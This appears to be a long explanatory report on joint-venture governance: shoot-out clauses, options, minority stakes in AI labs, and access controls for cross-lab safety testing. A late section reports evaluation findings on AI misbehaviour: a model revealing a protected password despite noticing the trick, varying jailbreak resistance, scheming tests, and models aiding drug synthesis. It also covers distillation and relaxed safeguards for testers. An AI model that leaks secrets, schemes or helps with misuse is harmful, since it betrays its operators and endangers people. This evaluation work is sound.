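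If the laser firm doesn't want to work with the buyer, a tag-along right lets it sell its own shares to that buyer at the same price. A drag-along right lets a partner that has found a buyer for the whole company force the other to sell too, so a small shareholder can't block a good sale. But the buyer might be the small shareholder's main competitor, so partners that have put secrets into the venture may want a list of companies to which neither can force the other to sell.

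### Options between the partners

A call option lets a partner buy the other's shares, and a put option lets it sell its own shares to the other. When Asea Brown Boveri and Westinghouse formed a joint venture in power generation, the contract gave Asea Brown Boveri a call and Westinghouse a put. Kogut took these terms to mean that Westinghouse was probably divesting and would give the new owner some help as it left.

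The price in the option affects how hard the partners work. Suppose the laser firm can buy the chip firm's half for a fixed $50 million. If the venture's value grows to $160 million, the laser firm will pay $50 million for shares worth $80 million, so the chip firm has little reason to help the venture grow beyond $100 million. If the chip firm has a put at the same price, it has little reason to stop the venture from losing value.

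If the partners have an appraiser set the price at the time of the sale, the appraiser may have to rely on information from the two parties to the dispute. Landeo and Spier (2013), writing about deadlocks in closely held businesses, point out that the accounts may not fully reflect what such a business is worth, and that the owners may know its value best.

*The Control and Performance of Joint Ventures* reports that assets in joint ventures earned higher returns than assets in fully controlled subsidiaries, except in ventures with option provisions. The options may have weakened the partners' effort, or firms may write options mainly into ventures they already expect to be short or risky, which would be another case of self-selection.

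### The shoot-out

Many joint ventures have two equal owners. *Ownership and Control in Joint Ventures* (Hauswald and Hege, 2011) attributes this to the risk that an owner with slightly more than half of the shares will use its control for its own benefit, which leads the other owner to contribute less. If each owns exactly half, neither can outvote the other, but the company may come to a standstill.

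A joint venture agreement usually defines deadlock, for example as the board failing to approve a budget at three meetings in a row. After a cooling-off period, either partner can send the other an irrevocable notice that states a price. The other must either buy the sender's shares at that price or sell its own at the same price. Lawyers call this a buy-sell clause, a shoot-out or Russian roulette. The definition needs care because a partner that wants to use the clause can create a deadlock by voting no.

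Suppose the whole company is worth $100 million to the laser firm and $60 million to the chip firm, and both know this. The laser firm names a price of $31 million for a half. The chip firm can sell its half for $31 million, or buy the other half at that price and gain $29 million, since the whole company is worth $60 million to it. It sells, and the company goes to the firm that values it more. If the laser firm had named $29 million, the chip firm would have bought.

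Naming a price first is an advantage when both values are known. The chip firm could have named $49 million, and the laser firm would have bought at that price.

This protection fails if the chip firm can't raise cash. The laser firm can then name a price of $20 million for a half that the chip firm values at $30 million. The chip firm would rather buy at that price, but it has to sell and loses $10 million. Omnibus Financial Group's operating agreement gave a partner 30 days to decide after receiving a notice, which is not long to find a lender. A poorer partner should ask for more time, or for the right to pay in instalments or bring in an outside investor.

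### When the values are private

The clause can also give the company to the wrong firm. Suppose each firm knows only what the company is worth to itself, and thinks that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. If the company is worth *v* to the firm that names the price, its best price for a half is

*v/4 + $12.5 million*.

Suppose the company is actually worth $80 million to the laser firm and $70 million to the chip firm. The laser firm expects to be the buyer, so it names a low price of $32.5 million for a half share. The chip firm buys at that price, although the company is worth $10 million more to the laser firm. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, pointed out this flaw and proposed an auction instead. With two equal owners, both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the company and pays the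 other the difference between the bids.

Under the same beliefs, the best bid in millions of dollars is *v²/200*. Firms with values of $100 million and $60 million bid $50 million and $18 million, so the winner pays the difference of $32 million, close to the price in the shoot-out. With values of $80 million and $70 million, the firm with the higher value wins again, but it pays only $7.5 million for a half that is worth $35 million to the chip firm. Although the chip firm could expect to end up with about $41 million before the bidding, its managers might still find $7.5 million hard to explain to shareholders.

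Cramton and colleagues prove that equal owners can always find a procedure that all of them would join willingly and that gives the company to the owner that values it most. An equal owner doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling, so it has less to gain from overstating or understating what the company is worth to it. No such procedure exists if a single owner holds everything. With two owners and the example's assumptions about what each believes the company is worth to the other, a procedure exists as long as the larger owner holds no more than 79 percent.

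De Frutos and Kittsteiner show that the ordinary shoot-out can work just as well if the right partner names the price. In the example, the chip firm would have named $30 million for a half, and the laser firm would have bought. To find the right partner, the two can bid for the right to choose whether to buy or sell. The winner pays the loser, who then names the price. Under De Frutos and Kittsteiner's formula, the chip firm drops out at $7.5 million and receives that sum. It then names $35 million, exactly what a half is worth to it, and the laser firm buys at that price.

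When values are private, each partner would rather choose whether to buy or sell than name the price, so without such bidding both may wait for the other to go first. Two partners in Ontario went to court over who had to name the price. Comcast and Telewest, equal owners of a London cable company, negotiated an agreement in 1998 that Comcast or its successor would name the price by the end of September 1999. The price was about £428 million, and Telewest chose to buy. Telewest had also agreed to buy another cable company for £125 million, and de Frutos and Kittsteiner suspect that this deal included a payment for the right to choose.

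These results assume that what one partner knows doesn't change what the company is worth to the other. That is doubtful for the switch venture, because if the furnaces were wearing out, the venture would be worth less to both firms, even if only the laser firm knew. Moldovanu argues in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* that in such cases unequal information becomes a major obstacle, along with unequal shares.

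### Why partners rarely use the clause

In a survey of American real estate investment trusts, all 33 respondents put shoot-out clauses in their agreements, but 82 percent said they rarely or never invoked them. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) argues that a partner can usually do better with an ordinary offer.

Suppose the deadlocked company is worth $80 million while the two firms share it, but would be worth $100 million to either one as sole owner. If the laser firm uses the clause, its best price is $50 million for a half, which leaves each firm with $50 million. The laser firm could instead offer to buy the chip firm's half for $41 million. If the chip firm's only alternative is to stay in the deadlock with a half worth $40 million, it accepts, and the laser firm ends up with $59 million. But the chip firm could refuse and use the clause itself, so the laser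 firm's advantage depends on how much further delay would cost them both.

A partner that knows less has even more reason to avoid the clause. If the chip firm names a price without knowing the state of the furnaces, the laser firm will buy when the company is worth more than that price and sell when it is worth less.

Brooks and colleagues tested this with 116 students, who played in pairs as equal owners of a company. Each company was worth either 150 or 400 tokens under shared ownership, and 100 more under a single owner. When both players knew the value, more than 90 percent of offers were ordinary, and 15 percent of pairs failed to part. When the player making the offer didn't know the value, 84 percent of offers were ordinary, and 51 percent of pairs failed to part if the company was worth 400. The most common offer in those games was 105 tokens for a half, which the better-informed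 partner always refused. Informed players used the clause in about a third of their offers, although the theory predicted that they never would.

The brewer Carlsberg seems to have avoided a shoot-out when it wanted full ownership of a Russian venture it shared with Scottish & Newcastle. It joined with Heineken to bid for Scottish & Newcastle itself instead of naming a price under the clause. Scottish & Newcastle went to arbitration, claiming that Carlsberg had breached their agreement, but accepted the takeover in April 2008 after months of costly negotiation. Partners can close this loophole by treating a takeover of either parent as a sale of that parent's shares in the venture.

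Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, argue that a Texas shoot-out clause can prevent a premature break-up even if neither partner uses it. Their explanation relies on partners being too unsure of each other's valuations to assign probabilities to them.

For the shotgun clause to work, the partners should make it compulsory after a deadlock and agree in advance who names the price. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, found that leaving this open led to unequal and inefficient outcomes, both in theory and in an experiment. When only one partner knows what the company is worth, that partner should name the price. In the model by Brooks and colleagues, the two then split the gain from parting in proportion to their ownership shares.

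### Patents, data and staff

The firms need to know what comes with the shares before they can judge a price. If the venture owns the patents, it keeps them when the shares are sold, and the chip firm may need a licence to keep selling chips that it designed with them. That licence makes the venture less valuable to the laser firm, so the firms should agree on it before either names a price. Data are easier to divide because both firms can keep a copy, but each can then pass its copy on to others.

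Staff are the hardest part of a joint venture to divide. The laser firm could sell its half for $50 million and hire back the six engineers who know how to grow the crystals. The chip firm would then own the furnaces but have nobody to run them. A promise not to recruit the venture's staff for a year or two reduces this risk, but the engineers can still resign.

### Changing or ending the agreement

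Partners can also renegotiate instead of parting. *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances* (Reuer and Ariño, 2000) surveyed Spanish firms about their alliances, 45 percent of which involved equity, and found that a fifth had renegotiated the contract. Renegotiation was more likely when the form of the alliance didn't suit the project, when the firm had invested heavily in assets specific to it, and when the firm's own strategy had changed. It was less likely when the contract contained more safeguards. A change in the business environment made no significant difference.

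The result on specific assets may reflect either a heavily invested firm's good reason to repair a bad agreement or its partner's opportunity to demand better terms. The main analysis covers only 71 alliances, about 14 of which had renegotiated, so it can't reliably separate the effects of seven factors. Still, if firms correct a poor choice of structure, some of the alliances that Sampson counted as mistakes may have changed their terms later.

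A contractual alliance is simpler to end than a joint venture. The firms have no jointly owned company to value, so they can let the contract expire or give notice, and each keeps its own people and equipment. But a partner that leaves loses only the future cooperation.

Under either form, the laser firm can recover its drawings and have the chip firm delete its files, but it can't recover what the chip firm's designers have learned. One of the eight safeguards that Reuer and Ariño asked about is a ban on using confidential information after the agreement ends, but the laser firm would have to prove a breach. It could also ask the chip firm to keep certain designers off competing products for a year, which is easier to check than whether they are using what they learned. AI labs face a similar problem when one has trained a model on the other's data. Deleting the data doesn't change the model,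 and deleting the model also destroys the work of the lab that trained it.

The firms could instead agree at the start on a fee to keep using each other's know-how after they part. The laser firm would then not need to prove that the chip firm had used any particular secret. The two firms will probably find it easier to settle on a fair fee before either knows how much it will learn from the other.

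## Minority stakes: what the large investors in AI labs bought

The chip firm could buy a fifth of the laser firm's shares, instead of paying a fee for its know-how, and do the research under a contract. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold minority stakes like this in AI labs they work with, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made many of the terms public.

### What shares add to a contract

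A shareholder bears part of any harm it does to the company. Suppose the chip firm could gain $40 million by misusing the laser know-how, and the misuse would cut the laser firm's value by $100 million. If the chip firm owned 20 percent of the shares, it would lose $20 million on them, so cheating would still be profitable. It would need to own at least 40 percent to remove the profit. The stake also doesn't restrain the laser firm, which owns nothing in its partner and can still put its weakest engineers on the project.

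Shares can also bring information. A contract for one project usually entitles the chip firm to reports on that project. A large shareholder in a private company can often negotiate for the full accounts, and sometimes for a board seat or a non-voting board observer. The chip firm might then learn that its partner will run out of cash in four months. As a shareholder, the chip firm may also get a veto over a few decisions, such as a sale of the company, but it still can't give its partner orders, just as it couldn't under a contract alone.

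A contract can reproduce the financial side of a stake. *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances* (Robinson and Stuart, 2002) discusses a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which a client's real cost of research can be the same with or without equity. A client that owns a fraction *s* of the research firm and pays it a fee *F* gets *sF* back through its shares, so its real cost is *(1 − s)F*. A $40 million fee with a 25 percent stake therefore costs the same as a $30 million fee with no stake. Drug companies that still buy shares in their research partners probably want more than a way to split the money.

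Robinson and Stuart examined 75 genomics contracts from before 1998, mostly between large drug companies and small biotechnology firms. Of the 72 that were alliances rather than joint ventures, 44 included equity. Deals with equity had higher royalties than deals without, as we would expect if the client gets part of the royalty back through its shares. But among the deals with equity, royalties hardly rose with the size of the stake, and Robinson and Stuart concluded that the shares did more than divide the proceeds.

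They found clauses that barred the drug company from buying more of its partner's shares on the open market, and they infer that shares give some control even without votes or a board seat. But a biotechnology firm might want such a clause only to prevent a later takeover, because it fears a larger stake rather than the one its partner already has.

The evidence that stakes help a partner learn is more tentative. Some investments in unlisted firms came with board seats, which let the drug company watch the whole firm, not only its own project. Robinson and Stuart also suggest that a drug company may rely on monitoring that earlier partners or investors already do, which could explain why stakes differ so much. They didn't yet have the data to test this. Every contract in the sample also released money in stages as the research reached milestones, so the drug companies could learn much about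 a project's progress without owning shares.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2019. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) described an arrangement that was to run until 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's intellectual property in its own products, the two companies shared revenue, and outside developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

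The two companies replaced much of this in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft (2025) reported a stake of roughly 27 percent, which it valued at about $135 billion, down from 32.5 percent before OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The stake had fallen to about 25 percent by June 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report. Microsoft had by then paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised.

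Microsoft owns a quarter of OpenAI's shares but doesn't control the company. It accounts for its stake by the equity method, which companies use when they have significant influence over another company but don't run it. Under the 2025 reorganisation, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board for some months but gave up the seat in July 2024.

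Microsoft's contract gives it much more. It has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and in the October agreement it kept its rights to the models' architecture and weights. A shorter licence covers OpenAI's confidential research methods. That licence was to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence.

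The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. This kind of clause is a sensible way to limit what a partner does with shared knowledge, because computing power is easier to measure than the origin of an idea. But the thresholds were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so the clause probably had little immediate effect.

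OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

In April 2026 the companies loosened the arrangement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI can sell through any cloud. New OpenAI products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Quartz (2026) reports the rate as 20 percent, citing a CNBC source. By Aghion and Tirole's arithmetic, each $100 that OpenAI pays reduces the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI by about $25, so Microsoft's net gain is about $75.

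Until April, the revenue share was to end when the panel verified AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The companies replaced that condition with a date, which doesn't require a panel's verification.

### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported at the closing of its public offering that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the listing and Google owned 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

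Neither investor can vote its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's strategic partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. The shares generally become voting stock when a holder such as Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

Even with votes, the two companies couldn't take control. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

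Anthropic has also promised to buy a great deal of computing from both investors, and it must pay "regardless of actual usage". Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, also reports a commitment of at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft and notes that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity. All three companies also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

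| | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | about 25% | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Control | none; OpenAI Foundation appoints directors | none; shares have no votes | none; shares have no votes |
| Use of the technology | licence to models and products through 2032 | sells Claude through its cloud | sells Claude through its cloud |
| Exclusivity | Azure gets products first | rival clouds also sell Claude | rival clouds also sell Claude |
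| Cloud spending promised by the lab | $250 billion on top of earlier commitments | at least $110 billion by April 2036 | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Revenue sharing | reportedly 20% through 2030, capped | fee on Claude sales | fee on Claude sales |

Only the first two rows describe the shares. The rest depends on contracts, whose terms could be the same if the investors owned no shares. Perhaps the labs would have refused those terms without the investment, so buying shares may have helped the investors get them, but the shares don't enforce the contracts.

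The public record has gaps. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's money.

### Safeguard, payment or option

Williamson's producer needed a hostage because the buyer could cancel after the producer had bought special equipment. A cloud company that builds data centres for one lab runs a similar risk, unless it can easily rent them to someone else. Anthropic's promise to pay for capacity it might not use protects the cloud company much as the hostage protected the producer. Because this protection comes from the contract, Amazon would have it even if it owned no shares in Anthropic.

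The shares restrain Amazon and Google instead. If Amazon lowered Anthropic's value by $10 billion, it would lose about $1.5 billion on its stake. That loss should discourage careless harm, but not a move that would earn Amazon several billion dollars elsewhere. Amazon sells its own Nova models and Google sells Gemini, so each could gain from what it learns about Claude.

Anthropic evidently doesn't think the shares remove this danger. It warns investors that its cloud partners can see its pricing and commercial terms on their platforms and may learn things about its operations that could help their competing efforts. It also warns that the partners may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other labs they have invested in.

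One clause in the filing directly addresses leakage to rivals, but it applies to staff. Rijo reports that employees lose a special class of stock if they join a competitor. The stock carries only limited votes and no economic rights, so an engineer with a good offer from a rival gives up little by leaving.

The investments look more like a way of paying for computing. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about twice the total it had paid into the company. It took in another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11 percent of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Not all of this revenue is profit, since Microsoft has to buy and power the machines, but it can still make sense for a seller to finance a customer that will spend the money, and more, on its products.

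The funding conditions also fit this explanation. Amazon releases some of its funding to Anthropic as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones, and Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Broadcom is the clearest case. It agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of quarterly rent on chips, and Anthropic can't draw any of that money in cash.

Amazon also made sure to get a share in Anthropic's growth, which financing a customer doesn't require. The notes it bought in 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Because Anthropic succeeded, Amazon can exchange the debt for shares that sold for $83, but if the company had failed, Amazon could have claimed repayment as a creditor, ahead of the shareholders.

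Amazon has converted only some of the notes. Converting the rest would give it about 1.54 billion more shares, worth $128 billion at the offer price, and raise its stake to 23.6 percent. In exchange, at the reported conversion prices, Amazon would give up between $3 billion and $8 billion of the debt it is owed.

This is good evidence that Amazon bought an option on growth. The notes were designed from the start to pay off in this way, which matters more than the size of the gain, since nobody could have counted on that in 2023. Google's position is less clear. It had invested about $23 billion before the listing, then bought another $10 billion of shares at $83, the same price the public paid.

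### Influence without a merger

The investors may also have wanted influence without a merger review. Non-voting shares would suit that purpose, and so would the limit that stops Amazon from converting its notes once its stake reaches a certain size. Amazon could have waived this limit for the listing but didn't. It may have preferred a stake that looked smaller to regulators, but it also had a financial reason to wait, since a note still offers some protection if the share price falls.

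Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied the three partnerships in a January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares and rights to revenue, along with some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds, and the investors could get sensitive technical and business information. The staff worried that such deals could harm competition by making it harder for a lab to change suppliers and for other developers to get computing power and talent. They did not find that anyone had broken the law.

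Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered whether the partnerships counted as mergers. British law lets it review a deal that gives one firm "material influence" over another, which takes much less than a majority of the shares. In September 2024 the authority dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small for the merger rules to apply. In November 2024 it decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control, so there was no new merger to review.

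These decisions are a poor guide to the partnerships in late 2026, because Anthropic is now far larger and Microsoft has given up much of its exclusivity. The decisions do show that a company can have considerable influence over a lab without owning most of it. Lina Khan, who opened the American inquiry when she chaired the commission, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

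Most of that influence seems to come from the contracts. Google can't vote on Anthropic's budget, but it supplies many of the chips Anthropic needs and sells Claude to customers Anthropic might not reach otherwise. If Google threatened to deliver capacity late, Anthropic would have to take the threat seriously whether Google owned 13 percent of its shares or none.

### Owners with stakes in each other

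Several of these investors have a stake in more than one lab. Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, also owns part of Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in a single quarter, and the company bought more shares alongside the public offering.

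Suppose the labs own a safety research company together, and a leak of something Anthropic reveals there moves $10 billion of value from Anthropic to a competitor. If the competitor is OpenAI, Amazon loses about $1.5 billion on its Anthropic shares and gains $0.5 billion on its OpenAI shares. Microsoft gains about $2.5 billion through OpenAI, less whatever it loses on its smaller holding in Anthropic. If the competitor is Google, Google loses $1.3 billion on its Anthropic shares but is still $8.7 billion ahead. The existing stakes therefore can't replace safeguards in the safety company itself, and Microsoft's stakes would reward it for a leak from Anthropic to OpenAI.

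The stakes also make it harder to tell how independent the owners are. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each owned a quarter of the safety company, Microsoft would have an economic interest of about 31 percent, counting its share of OpenAI's quarter, and Google would have about 28 percent, counting its share of Anthropic's. Google couldn't tell Anthropic how to vote on the safety company's board, but Anthropic might hesitate to oppose a supplier from which it has promised to buy $121 billion of computing. If the safety company found a fault that delayed the next Claude model, Google would lose on its Anthropic shares but might sell more of Gemini.

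The investments are a weak precedent for such a company. Amazon and Google bought into a fast-growing business that would spend heavily on their cloud services. A safety laboratory that gave away its results would offer them no such growth and would buy far less computing power.

The labs would also have to check their existing licences before they shared anything. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI develop a method for testing models and own it jointly. Microsoft might then claim the right to use it under its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, even though Anthropic never agreed to share it. The labs could keep joint work out of such licences, but OpenAI might need Microsoft's consent.

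## Technical access controls as a substitute for shared ownership

The laser firm could also keep the laser in its own building and let the chip designers run it over a network. They could send it any current they like and record the light, but they would never see a furnace, a mounting or a list of failed materials. AI models suit this arrangement better than lasers do, because most people already use them over a network. A rival can query a model for months without having a copy of its weights.

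Shared ownership raises the left side of the earlier condition for keeping faith, *sV + H ≥ g*, while access controls reduce *g*, the gain from cheating. If the remote bench cut the chip firm's gain from $40 million to $8 million, a 10% stake in a $100 million venture would be enough to restrain it, and so would an ordinary contract worth $8 million to it. But the light doesn't show the designers why the laser drifts as it warms up, and to find that out they need closer access, which exposes more of the technology.

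### From a public interface to a copy of the weights

| Form of access | What a researcher can learn | What can leak | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | how a released model behaves | answers that a rival can train on | the lab, at once |
| Interface with some safeguards off | what the model does when its filters fail | dangerous answers, as well as training material | the lab, at once |
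| Supervised on-site work | how the lab trains and tests its models, including unreleased ones | plans, methods and results that visitors remember | the lab, but visitors keep what they have learned |
| Secure enclave | whatever an approved program can compute from the weights or data | the program's output, or more if the hardware fails | whoever holds the keys |
| Copy of the weights | almost anything about the finished model, including its internal workings | the model itself | nobody, in practice |

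The order is only rough. An enclave can hold the weights and still expose less than a visitor who has lunch with the engineers.

Labs put filters around their models to block dangerous questions and answers. When the filters are on, a tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from a filter or from the model's own training, so safety researchers ask labs to switch some of the filters off.

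A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Suppose one lab wants to run secret test questions on another's model. Over an ordinary interface, it has to send the questions to the rival's servers, where the rival could keep them and train its next model to pass. With an enclave, the two labs first agree on a program. The hardware produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running, and each lab checks the statement before releasing the key to its own data. The program runs the questions on the model and outputs only the scores.

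The labs still have to make sure that the program doesn't leak the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the enclave releases at most one megabyte of results a day, copying the whole model would take about 2,700 years. But a size limit doesn't protect a secret that fits in a sentence, and security researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, especially when they had physical access to the machine. Enclaves also suit planned tests better than open-ended research, because a researcher who wants to investigate a strange score has to get both labs to approve another program.

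With a copy of the weights, she could trace the model's internal activity herself, or retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A contract can require her employer to delete the copy later, but the lab can't check that no other copy exists.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and neither lab handed over weights. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs relaxed some external safeguards. The tests covered only models that the public could already use, so Anthropic's didn't include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched that August.

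In one test, OpenAI put a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In a similar case, Opus 4 identified the trick in its written reasoning but revealed the password anyway. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini did. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused as often as 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

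Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Interface access was therefore enough to find real faults in a rival's models, but the comparisons between labs are less reliable. OpenAI's testers developed some of their attacks against OpenAI's own models and then reused them on Claude, so Claude may have scored well on those tests partly because nobody had looked for its particular weaknesses. Interface access also gives researchers little help in explaining results. Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests when OpenAI switched its reasoning on, and a researcher trying to explain that would probably want to see how Anthropic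 had trained it.

Shortly before the labs published these results, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, dates the announcement to 1 August and reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to OpenAI's engineers using its coding tool, Claude Code, while testing GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for ordinary benchmarking and safety improvements. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder.

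Anthropic could act as soon as it objected to what OpenAI was doing, without persuading a judge or dissolving a company, whereas the laser firm might wait three years for evidence of a leak. The exception for safety is hard to apply because a lab that learns where a rival's model refuses more sensibly can use the result to make its own product both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing as well as on self-harm and defamation.

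### Copying a model through its answers

Even a partner that never gets the weights can copy some of what a model does. In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and collects the answers. It then adjusts the student to reduce

*L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]*,

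where *y₁* to *yₙ* are the words of the teacher's answer and *p(yᵢ)* is the probability that the student gives to each word, considering the question and the words before it. As *L* falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. It doesn't acquire the teacher's weights or training methods, but it can acquire skills that cost the teacher's developer a great deal to produce.

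In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. On either account, outsiders took something valuable through an interface meant to let them use the models but not copy them.

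A safety test needs far fewer answers from a model than distillation does. Suppose a test needs 20,000 answers and a useful distillation would need five million. The tested lab could limit its partner to 50,000 answers without hindering the test. The partner might buy the rest through accounts in other names, but it could have done that without any safety agreement.

Limiting how much a partner can query a model works less well when the partner has deeper access. Each example is more useful to a rival if it includes the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because a rival can train its own model to reach answers the same way. A few hundred well-chosen questions would also reveal how strong an unreleased model is, which a rival could use to time its own launch.

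### Letting evaluators inside

For the closest access, the labs have turned to organisations that don't sell a competing model. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It supplied six METR employees with company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI named four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

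| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people for four months | staff on site for six weeks |
| Access | close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | a handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| Publication | its own risk assessments, with no veto for Anthropic | two reports | one report, on released models only |
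| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR had been in a weaker position at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It didn't, and it redacted nothing.

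The closer access produced a much more heavily redacted report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Readers get METR's conclusion and a description of what is missing, and have to trust METR for the rest. A rival lab that wanted to build on the work would get little more.

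OpenAI controls more of the process. It must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will see at least one internal model but can't publish results about it, though its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before the public hears of them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable when a report describes a way around a safeguard, but it is harder to justify when a finding would only embarrass the lab before a launch. The agreement should therefore set a maximum delay.

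Apollo's staff may not publish what they learn in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also exclude an engineer's accurate warning.

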